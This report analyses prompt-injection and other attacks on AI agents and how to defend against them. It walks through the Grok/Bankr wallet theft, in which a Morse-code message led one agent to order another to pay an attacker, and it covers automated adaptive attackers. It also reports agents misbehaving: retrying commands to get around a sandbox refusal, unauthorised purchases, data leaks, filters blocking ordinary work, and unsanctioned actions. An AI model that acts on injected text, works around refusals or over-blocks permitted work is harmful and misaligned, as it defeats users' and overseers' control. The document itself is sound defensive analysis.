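Claude Code served only as a lure, and any popular extension would have worked, much as any program could have had the Plugin4Shell flaw. Nobody fooled a model at any stage. AI was relevant earlier in the attack, because coding agents handle passwords while they work and the companies that run them want records of that work as training data. The passwords left in Cursor's records were enough to get an intruder from a supplier's storage into Cursor's internal tools, even though Cursor says that less than 0.01% of its customers had credentials exposed.

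### Grok and Bankr

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing to its bot on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, including the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody at xAI managed Grok's wallet. As BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* explains, whoever controlled Grok's account controlled the wallet. Grok replies publicly to strangers, so a stranger who could get it to write an instruction to Bankr's bot could spend the money.

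On 4 May 2026 somebody did. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* pieced together four steps from posts on X:

1. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked more powerful transfers.
2. He posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded the message and posted the result, which tagged Bankr's bot and asked it to send 3 billion DRB, a small cryptocurrency.
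4. Bankr's bot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the coins to the attacker.

The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, so there's no doubt that it happened. The Morse code message is less certain, because the attacker deleted it and reporters had to rely on other people's descriptions. The coins were worth between $155,000 and $200,000. BeInCrypto puts them at about $174,000 and says the attacker quickly moved and sold them, then deleted his X profile.

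Bankr's developer said 80% of the money was returned. A group representing DRB holders said the attacker offered to return the money only after they had found out who he was. Some reports described the remaining 20%, around $35,000 according to BeInCrypto, as an informal reward for finding the flaw, but the group called the whole incident theft.

It's hard to say which of the two agents made the mistake. Decoding Morse code is harmless, and Grok may have had no information showing that its reply would work as a payment order. Bankr's bot received a clear order from the account that owned the wallet. The attack is a good example of the confused deputy described earlier, because the attacker used Grok's authority over the wallet.

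An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok so that one model couldn't pass an injection on to another. The developers left that rule out when they rewrote the agent, then added a stronger version after the theft. They also said that account owners can turn off payments triggered by replies on X, but this helps little when the owner may not know that the account has a wallet.

Money later disappeared from 14 Bankr wallets, and people disputed the cause at first. Early accounts of a theft often get the cause wrong, so the involvement of the same company is not enough to classify this as a second prompt injection.

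### The $40 million that AI agents supposedly lost

Another claim circulates in articles about AI wallets. Spark's *AI Wallets Under Attack* (2026) says that in January 2026 attackers poisoned the memory of AI trading agents on Solana, a blockchain network, and caused losses of more than $40 million. If this were true, it would be the most expensive attack on AI agents described here, at more than 200 times the value of the Grok theft.

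Spark claims that attackers planted instructions in the agents' long-term memory through compromised MCP software, which connects agents to tools. The agents then reportedly transferred out more than 261,000 SOL, Solana's cryptocurrency. Spark names the main victim as Step Finance, a company that runs services on Solana, and says that $4.7 million was recovered.

In a statement at the time, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026), Step Finance said that about $40 million had left its treasury on 31 January as "a result of our executive team's devices being compromised". It had recovered about $3.7 million in one set of assets and $1 million in others. These amounts add up to the $4.7 million in Spark's account, so the two accounts almost certainly describe the same theft. The company did not mention AI agents, poisoned memory or MCP in the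 statement.

Behnke (2026), in a security firm's analysis titled *Explained*, agrees with the company that the root cause was compromised devices, which probably exposed the private keys to Step Finance's wallets. Behnke's estimate of the loss is lower, at $30 million.

The primary sources therefore don't support the claim. Step Finance may also have run trading agents, and someone may have tampered with them, but a thief with the private keys to a treasury doesn't need to trick an agent into paying him. It is unclear where the memory-poisoning story originated. Spark sells a wallet system that it recommends for AI agents, so it benefits if readers believe such agents have already lost tens of millions.

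The story probably spread because the method is real. The attack it describes sounds like a larger version of the false-memory attack on ElizaOS. Spark also gets the Grok theft partly wrong. It describes Grok sending the coins itself through a direct connection to the wallet, which leaves out Bankr's bot and therefore the most important mistake.

The Step Finance loss doesn't belong in a total of losses from attacks on AI agents, because it came from the theft of ordinary wallet keys. Added to the Grok theft, it would make up more than 99% of the total.

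### Cars and robots

*A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) describes the best-known disruption of a robotaxi service, which required no hacking. Riley Walz got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at the same time. The cars piled up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning.

Pranksters ordered 50 Waymo cars to a street with no room for them. This was a denial-of-service attack, which blocks a service by flooding it with requests. Waymo lost an evening's business, and the pranksters gained only attention. Every order was genuine, and each car drove where its customer had asked. The weak point was the booking system, which evidently accepted all 50 trips despite the lack of room.

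In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. This exploited the driving software, since a human driver would have got out and taken it off. The incidents support the suspicion that making a robotaxi stop is far easier than making it crash.

Attackers have broken into household robots by more conventional means, without having to fool the robots' AI. In May 2024 someone took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several US cities and used their speakers to shout racist abuse at the owners, as Australia's ABC News later reported. The manufacturer blamed "credential stuffing", in which an intruder tries passwords that have leaked from other websites.

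Apart from military interference with satellite navigation, few malicious attacks on working vehicles, drones and robots seem to be well documented. Hong's article warns about hackers and robotaxis, and the only attack on a robotaxi it describes is Walz's prank. Its main expert, who works for the vehicle software company QNX, expects attackers to target the systems around a car more often than the steering.

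The profit model predicts few such attacks, but some may go unreported. An operator has little reason to announce that someone has tampered with its fleet, and if a false signal made a car brake unnecessarily, the operator might blame an ordinary sensor fault.

### The causes compared

| Main cause | Case | Did the attacker fool a model? | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text, followed by a token that Cline failed to revoke | Cline, January and February 2026 | Very likely | About 4,000 downloads of a release that installed an unwanted agent |
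| Malicious packages with attractive documentation | PromptMink, from September 2025 | Probably, in at least one project | Stolen credentials, total loss unclear |
| One agent treating another's posts as orders | Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | Yes | $155,000 to $200,000, about 80% of it returned |
| A supplier's exposed key and passwords in stored records | Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | No | At most 5,000 users offered a backdoor |
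| Compromised executives' devices | Step Finance, January 2026 | No sign of it | $30 million to $40 million |
| Many genuine orders at once | Waymo prank | No | No rides until the next morning |

None of these attacks succeeded by fooling the model alone. The Cline attacker also needed a shared cache and a token the company had overlooked, and the Grok attacker needed Bankr to have dropped its own safety rule. This is mildly encouraging, because companies know how to fix such problems. Calling these cases "prompt injection" also leaves out most of what the victims could have done differently.

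In four of the six cases, attackers used stolen credentials to gain access, stole credentials, or did both. One would expect this if attackers treat AI systems mainly as a new way to get things they already wanted.

### Attacks that never become case reports

Six cases are far too few to show which causes are most common. Like the monitoring data, they also come mostly from places that outsiders can watch. Cline's bug reports and releases were public, PromptMink used a public registry, the Grok theft took place on X and a public blockchain, and the Waymos were blocking a street. A bank whose internal agent was hijacked could deal with the incident without disclosing it. Public cases therefore overrepresent open-source software and cryptocurrency, and they may badly underrepresent ordinary companies.

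Even public attacks can be hard to reconstruct. The Cline attacker deleted his scripts, and Bargury couldn't recover them. The attacker had copied the method before Khan's disclosure. If a public archive hadn't kept the deleted bug report, people might still believe that the break-in followed the disclosure and that Khan was partly responsible.

Failed attacks are rarely reported, even though successful ones can get wide coverage. According to Bargury, three different accounts tried similar tricks on New Relic's test repository within days. Their attempts became known only because one of the accounts went on to attack Cline. Other people may have sent injected bug reports to Cline's bot without success.

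For the same reason, case reports can't show what share of attacks succeed. Two or three confirmed hijackings of bots like Cline's in a year could mean that the attacks rarely work, or that few people have tried them yet.

Incident databases help people find cases but don't solve these problems. The AI Incident Database groups five reports about Cline under one incident, so a reader won't count them five times. AI wrote the OECD incident monitor's entry for the Grok theft, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*. The entry gives the loss as $150,000 to $200,000 in one place and $155,000 to $180,000 in another, and it files the theft under harm caused by an AI system's "malfunction". Yearly counts of such entries depend on how many journalists covered AI, how the software sorted their articles, and whether the first reports had the cause right.

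## Tests of defences

A defence can make a model harder to fool, or it can limit what a fooled model can do. AI companies publish many figures on how often attacks fool their models, but figures on how well limits work are much scarcer, partly because a limit's value depends on how each customer sets it up.

### Training models to resist injection

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by giving it tasks in which an email, file or web page contains hostile instructions, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without following them. Writing such attacks by hand is slow, so OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on an internal test, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI used GPT-Red for both the training and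 the test, so Astra may do worse against an attacker that uses different methods.

OpenAI also planted a message board where an agent would find it while browsing, with posts urging the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed those instructions 52% of the time, while Astra never followed them.

Gray Swan, a security company, runs a harder test that several AI companies use. The company collects attacks from public competitions, like the one Dziemian and colleagues described, and keeps those that work on several models. The table shows results from September 2026 on nearly identical sets of about 1,800 attacks. Anthropic published all the results except Astra's, which comes from OpenAI.

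| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Protection during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Filters against misuse, none against injection |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Filters against misuse, none against injection |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Filters against misuse, none against injection |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI's safeguards |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Whatever Google's public version includes |

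Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single attempt.

These rates are hard to compare across months because Gray Swan keeps adding attacks. Opus 5's rate was 2.0% in July, according to Schneier, and 4.8% in September. The September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the rise. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose similarly, from 20.0% to 27.0%. Anthropic also leaves out models that the competitors had targeted directly, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than other models.

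Google has published less. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company catalogues new attacks, generates variants of them and trains Gemini on the result. Google then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail with and without each defence. Gavish says training has made attacks succeed less often without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no rates, so the best figure for a Google model comes from a competitor's document.

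Agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard remain the easiest to hijack, although models have improved most on these tasks. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in such tasks and 0.3% of the time in coding. In February 2026, attackers who had 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's September test had 14 scenarios, so the test of Opus 4.6 was probably similar. In the September test, attackers with 200 attempts at each scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of the 14.

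Cheaper models are also getting better at resisting attacks. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, again mostly in tasks that involved operating a screen.

### Filters and false alarms

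A filter is a separate model or program that checks an agent's inputs or outputs. Google uses classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files and discard them before Gemini answers. Anthropic's "probes" inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. Claude Code's auto mode combines these probes with its check on the agent's actions, so an attack has to get past both.

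Filters have a problem with rare events. Suppose one web page in 100,000 is malicious, close to the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, and a filter catches 99% of malicious pages but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If agents read 10 million pages:

- 100 pages are malicious, and the filter catches 99 of them
- 9,999,900 pages are harmless, and the filter flags 99,999 of them.

That is about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack, so a flagged page has only a 0.1% chance of being malicious. To reduce this to one false alarm per attack, the filter could flag at most about one harmless page in 100,000.

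Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. An agent that silently skips 1% of the pages it finds can usually still complete its task. If every alarm goes to a person, that person will see a thousand false alarms for each attack and will soon stop checking. Requiring a second, independent filter with the same error rates to agree before raising an alarm would cut this to about ten false alarms per attack, but the system would miss 2% of attacks instead of 1%. In practice, two filters trained on similar examples will make some of the same mistakes.

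But if someone targets a particular agent, and one in 100 emails in its inbox is an attack, half of the same filter's alarms will be correct.

False alarms also add up over a long task. Anthropic said in March 2026 that auto mode wrongly blocked about 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent would be blocked unnecessarily about once every 250 actions on average.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

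In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they tested 12 recently published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

Attackers can automate much of the tuning of a prompt injection. Willison, in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, describes a Google DeepMind test built around an imaginary email assistant. The user has mentioned a passport number or similar detail and asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker has written. One attacking program uses a scoring system to estimate how likely its email is to work, revises the text, and repeats. Another adds random tokens to the end of the email and keeps those that raise the score. Willison considers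 the research interesting but doubts that filters tested this way will ever be good enough to rely on.

Anthropic's September results include tests with an adaptive attacker called Shade, also made by Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with extended reasoning on.

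| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 resisted 97% of attempts at first but only 9% later, and the only important difference was a better attacker. The probes cut successful attempts on Opus 5 by four-fifths, although the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. They made little difference on Sonnet 5.

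Anthropic rightly calls this setting highly permissive. The attacker practised on the exact tasks in the test, whereas a real attacker seldom knows what the victim will ask an agent to do, and 200 attempts might attract attention. The rates are useful mainly as stress-test results. A score near zero is also hard to take at face value. An earlier version of the coding test recorded no successful attacks against Opus 4.6, whereas VentureBeat gives a rate of 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8, or 2.09% with safeguards. Gray Swan had kept improving the attacker, so the newer model probably wasn't worse at resisting injection.

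The most encouraging results come from tests of browser agents. The Decoder reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a newer set of 110 scenarios, which Anthropic used in September, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.09% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode. For Fable 5.1, auto mode cut the rate from 2.64% to zero. But professional testers had developed the September attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody had tuned them to beat auto mode. The August attack on Claude Code, which targeted auto mode, reportedly worked most of the time.

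### When one safeguard weakens another

Fable 5.1 also has filters against misuse, such as requests for malware. When a request triggers a filter, the product can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This mattered a great deal in the coding tests because injected text often looks like a request for help with hacking.

Against the earlier version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Against the stronger version, attacks succeeded in none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Attackers who trip the misuse filter therefore reach a model that is easier to attack.

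Those zeros probably make Fable 5.1 look somewhat better than it is. The filter decided which requests went to which model, so those Fable 5.1 answered may have contained the milder attacks.

The misuse filters also reduce performance on ordinary work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its filters reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

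### CaMeL

Some researchers assume that attackers will fool any model that reads their text. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, which does not let such a model decide what to do. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the details are in the meeting notes, the model that reads the notes does not choose which actions to take.

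1. A planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, finds Bob's address and the name of the document, fetches the document and emails it.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and fills in the address and the document's name.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may see it.
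4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule written in code, such as "a document may go only to people who already have access to it".

An attacker might slip a line into the notes telling the assistant to forward the company's accounts. The planning model never reads the notes, so it can't add that step. The second model does read them, and the attacker might get it to return a false address for Bob. The program would then try to send the document to the attacker, but the interpreter would find that the document can't be shared with that address and would block the email or ask the user.

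CaMeL's protection comes from its interpreter's rules, so it holds however the attacker words the attack. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive.

The defence's guarantee is limited. The second model can still return a false summary of the notes. The defence also depends on someone writing sensible rules for every tool, because a rule that allows payments to anyone would not stop a payment to an attacker.

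Coding agents may also lose more than the seven points. CaMeL has to plan before it reads untrusted text, so it can't easily handle a request such as "do the jobs listed in this email". Coding agents work like that most of the time, since they run a test, read the error and then decide what to try next.

### The Rule of Two

Meta proposed something simpler in October 2025, called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent that acts without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

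- it processes text that an attacker could have written
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should take that person's place. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers harmful changes, such as deleted files, as well as theft.

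The rule is appealing largely because a designer can apply it in an afternoon. For example, an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports could keep its ability to add labels but lose its access to secrets. But an agent with no private data can still post an attacker's message in public or fill a database with rubbish. The rule also doesn't fully cover memory, because a false record planted in one session can cause a payment in a later one, as happened with ElizaOS.

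The rule is also of little help with the agents that people most want. A coding agent that fixes reported bugs has to read the reports, use the company's private code and submit changes, so the rule requires a human to supervise all such work.

### Sandboxes and narrower access

A sandbox lets the operating system enforce limits that an agent can't get around by persuasion. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file access and network connections. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access may be able to change the settings that confine it.

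A sandbox that allowed connections only to a few approved sites would have stopped most of the thefts in Zhu and colleagues' tests of Codex, whether or not the model detected the attack. Secrets can still leak through an approved site, however. If the list includes GitHub, an attacker can have the agent upload a secret to his own GitHub project. A sandbox also doesn't protect against a backdoor that the agent writes into the code it was asked to produce, because the developer takes that code out of the sandbox.

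Anthropic found that sandboxing also cut permission requests by 84% in its own use, because the agent no longer needed permission for commands that could do no harm outside the sandbox.

Agents sometimes need to run a command outside the sandbox, and in OpenAI's Codex a second model can review such commands. When OpenAI tested how agents respond to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of cases, nearly always by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test involved no attacker, but a hijacked agent could also keep trying. The reviewing model might eventually approve a command, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer every time.

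Some limits are very narrow. An agent can leak a secret by putting it in the web address of a picture in its reply, because the user's software contacts the attacker's server to load the picture. Google's software doesn't display pictures from outside addresses in Gemini's replies, so this attack fails even when the model has followed the injected instructions.

Least privilege works on the same principle. Cline could have blocked the attacker's likely route by giving its bug-report bot a separate cache or by using different passwords for test and real releases.

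Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Package registries such as npm now let a release job prove its identity and receive a token that expires soon afterwards, so there is no permanent password to steal. A token that lasted minutes would have forced Cline's attacker to act while the release job was running, which is harder but still possible for someone who controls that job.

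### How closely people check what they approve

Many of these designs fall back on human approval when their rules don't cover a case. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. That figure doesn't by itself show that users were careless, because most requests are harmless and should be approved.

People also seem to tire of being asked for approval. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

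Older research on browser warnings supports the same conclusion. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, which were often false alarms. In both browsers, people clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. People evidently heed some warnings, probably in part because few of those are false alarms, although the warnings also differed in wording and design.

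Asking less often should therefore make each question more effective, but the model has to ask at the right times. OpenAI gave its models a policy requiring the user's approval before actions such as purchases, then tested them in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra, but Astra's rate of data leaks didn't improve. These tests again had no attacker, and someone who can inject instructions might tell the model that the user has already agreed.

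Approval also protects the user only if the screen shows accurately what the action will do. In the attack that Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated, the developer would have seen a routine set-up command. A hijacked agent that describes its own actions can make a theft look like an ordinary payment, so the software that carries out the action should supply the description.

### Software packages

Two controls for code cover the packages that an agent installs. The first checks a package's origin. A registry can attach a signed record of the project and build process that produced the package, and the installer can refuse any package without one. This check would expose a release that someone published by hand with a stolen password, as in Cline's case. It wouldn't have stopped PromptMink, whose attackers published their own packages under their own accounts.

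The other control is to wait before installing new versions. Some package managers can enforce this by refusing any version less than, say, a week old. William Woodruff, a security engineer, looked at ten supply-chain attacks in late 2025 and found that in eight of them the malicious version had been available for less than a week. Cline's unauthorised release was available for about eight hours, so a one-day delay would have protected everyone who had set one.

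Malware can still be discovered if everybody waits, because security companies scan new packages automatically. One of them flagged the Cline release within minutes. A more serious problem is that the delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so firms need a way to make exceptions. An agent shouldn't be able to grant one itself, because an attacker would also describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix. Delay also does little against slow campaigns such as PromptMink, in which some packages stayed up long enough to build a reputation.

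### Payments

Spending caps directly reduce the attacker's profit. If every wallet had a cap of $10 a day and owners noticed the theft within a day, the $5,000 web page in the earlier example would have to reach 25,000 agents to break even, instead of 5,000. The cap has to apply to total spending, because an attacker can get around a limit on each payment by making more payments.

A list of approved recipients is stronger against theft, because it blocks payments to anyone not on it. It would have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet, assuming the attacker couldn't edit the list through the same chat. It suits a firm that pays the same suppliers every month, but hardly suits a shopping agent. It also doesn't protect against an approved seller who lies about the goods.

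For larger sums, the owner can approve the payment somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a banking app on a phone. The app should show the amount and recipient from the payment order itself, and the approval should be valid only for that order. Keeping approval out of the agent's reach matters because asking for confirmation in the chat only partly protected the agents that Patlan and colleagues tested. There, the model under attack also decided whether to ask. If the wallet can't pay without a signature from the phone, ordinary software controls that step instead.

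Good published tests of these payment controls are hard to find. The case for them is based mostly on how they work and on thefts, like the one involving Grok, that they would have prevented.

### Vehicles, drones and robots

Designers of a machine that compares its sensors must decide what it does when they disagree. Suppose a car has two independent sensors, and an attacker can fool each one 10% of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker can hide a real obstacle only 1% of the time but can create a false one 19% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, these percentages are reversed. Most designers prefer false stops to collisions, which may be another reason robotaxis are easier to stop than to crash.

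Combining sensors also helps less when the software relies too much on one of them. In 2020 Junjie Shen and colleagues attacked a positioning system that combined satellite navigation with lidar and motion sensors. They waited until the system was relying heavily on the satellite signal, then increased the error in that signal. In simulations based on recorded drives, they pushed the car off the road at least 97% of the time.

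Authenticated navigation signals help receivers detect false data. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered these signals to civilian users since July 2025. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short code computed from a secret key, then reveals the key some seconds later so the receiver can check the code. To send false data that passes the check, an attacker would need the key before the satellite releases it.

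An attacker can still record the real signals and rebroadcast them with a slight delay, which shifts the position the receiver calculates. An attacker can also jam the signals. The service helps only receivers that support it.

When a machine detects that its sensors may be unreliable, it can make a safe stop, such as a car pulling over, a drone landing or a robot arm freezing. This limits the damage from almost any attack. However, it also lets vandals disable the machine on purpose, as people in San Francisco did to driverless cars with traffic cones, and stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. A drone that flies home when its navigation is unreliable may need that same navigation to get there.

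### Better models or tighter limits

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and Gavish doesn't expect a permanent solution either. The companies still put much of their effort into making models more resistant, with good reason. A more resistant model protects every customer at once, including those who never change a setting. Resistance also seems to reduce usefulness only a little, whereas limits often reduce it a lot. The crude attacks that make up most of what researchers find in public already fail against nearly all strong models, so resistance may be enough for an agent that drafts emails or sorts photographs.

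The case for limits is strongest where a single successful attack could do serious damage. Resistance scores measure how a model did against particular attackers, and Opus 5's results show how quickly a better attacker can change them. A $10 spending cap holds however skilled the attacker is. Anyone who gives an agent a large wallet or the right to publish software should assume that somebody will eventually fool it. The evidence from adaptive attacks supports that assumption much more strongly than the scores near zero contradict it.

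Limits can fail because people have to choose them, configure them and leave them switched on. Bankr had a rule that would have prevented the theft from Grok's wallet, but lost it in a rewrite. Better models help here too, because a model that seldom needs people's approval gives them fewer prompts that they might ignore.

False information is the hardest case for both injection training and CaMeL. If a trading agent acts on a fake report of a chief executive's arrest, it hasn't followed a hostile instruction, so injection training doesn't apply. CaMeL's rules would also allow the trade if the user had asked the agent to trade. A cap on the size of the trade would still limit the loss. To avoid the mistake, the agent would have to check the report against a source the attacker doesn't control, and it may have only seconds to do so before the price moves.

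## What experts, standards and laws ask of operators

Limits such as spending caps protect only the operators that adopt them. Experts, standards bodies and governments have said what operators should do, and some of it is now law. Their advice is good evidence of what informed people think is necessary, but weaker evidence that the measures work. In their July 2026 agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues call for research into whether organisations that score well in AI security audits have fewer incidents.

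### What one group of experts put first

Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 experts, but fewer people produced each score. Five experts, of 30 invited, gave early interviews that helped produce a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people, half of them from industry, then attended a workshop, where they added ideas and rated each project's importance. Seven more estimated the effort each project would take. The researchers counted existing work on each project and calculated:

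cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Audits of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
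| Tamper-proof hardware for models | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Specifications for elite attack tests | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness are almost opposites. A hub of free training material came first for cost-effectiveness because it takes little work, although the experts rated it far less important than the other projects in the table. Confidential computing scored badly partly because the formula gives lower scores to crowded fields. The formula is based on the assumption that a new effort contributes no more than each existing one, so a low score doesn't mean the people already working on a problem should stop.

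Small changes in the experts' ratings could reorder the importance ranking. Experts rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If one of 14 experts raises a project's rating from 4 to 5, its average rises by 6.4 points. Two such changes would lift the tenth project above the first. The experts' ratings varied more than usual for the deterrence strategy and were among the most consistent for confidential computing.

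Some of the authors could profit from the recommendations, as the paper discloses. Three work for Irregular, which sells attack tests and audits to AI companies, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Audits scored second and attack tests third on cost-effectiveness, although the published top ten leaves audits out. Another author co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for agents. Workshop participants set the importance scores, but Irregular's researchers helped design the workshop. RAND, the research institute that co-produced the paper, had independent reviewers check for bias.

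### Protecting model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The deterrence strategy, confidential computing and tamper-proof hardware deal largely with the theft of weights.

Gekker and colleagues give several reasons for the high ranking. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief gets the result without doing the research. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further on relatively few examples, then distribute the altered copy. Theft also matters to operators because stolen weights let an attacker practise white-box attacks in private.

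Encryption can protect weights in storage or on a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them during that step:

1. The processor sets aside an isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read.
2. The hardware produces a cryptographic proof of which code is running there, a step called attestation.
3. The owner's system checks the proof before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

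Major chipmakers and cloud companies already sell this technology. It also lets a bank verify that its AI supplier's staff can't read the bank's data. But these systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights.

The proposed "secure weight module" would remove most of those components. It would be a sealed device that stores the weights, runs the model and accepts only a few kinds of request. It would have no operating system to break into, and its circuits would keep the weights apart from users' inputs and the model's outputs. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10%, and expect the complete module to take several years. Even with the module, an attacker could copy the model by training another one on its answers. The designers could limit how much each answer reveals, but nobody has proved that this can stop such copying.

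None of this protects against prompt injection, because a model whose weights are perfectly secured can still read an attacker's instructions in an email. No case described earlier involved stolen weights, so the high ranking reflects how much harm a theft could do more than how often thefts have succeeded.

### Guidance on AI agents

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, announced it on 1 May. The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. By that standard, it is hard to justify letting a coding agent read a company's private source code, yet most developers in the surveys use coding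 agents every week.

In one of its examples, a company gives an AI agent that handles purchasing broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, then never reviews that access. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. To prevent this, the guidance recommends that each agent have its own identity and keys, that systems check permissions at every action, and that agents be unable to alter logs or expand their own access.

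Some of the guidance's other advice looks weaker. It recommends having a second agent check new tasks and several agents approve moderately important decisions, but agents that run on similar models aren't independent checks. It also recommends keeping persuasive language out of tool descriptions, which would make campaigns like PromptMink harder, but only if the marketplaces enforce it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is stricter. In its post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The post also cites a rule from Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Cline's bot could not have run shell commands while reading a stranger's bug report.

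The centre has since warned that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 20 August 2026, after several AI models had taken unsanctioned actions, it issued interim advice that formal guidance will replace. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre recommends blocking network connections by default, using short-lived credentials and being able to halt an agent immediately. These limits also restrict a hijacked agent.

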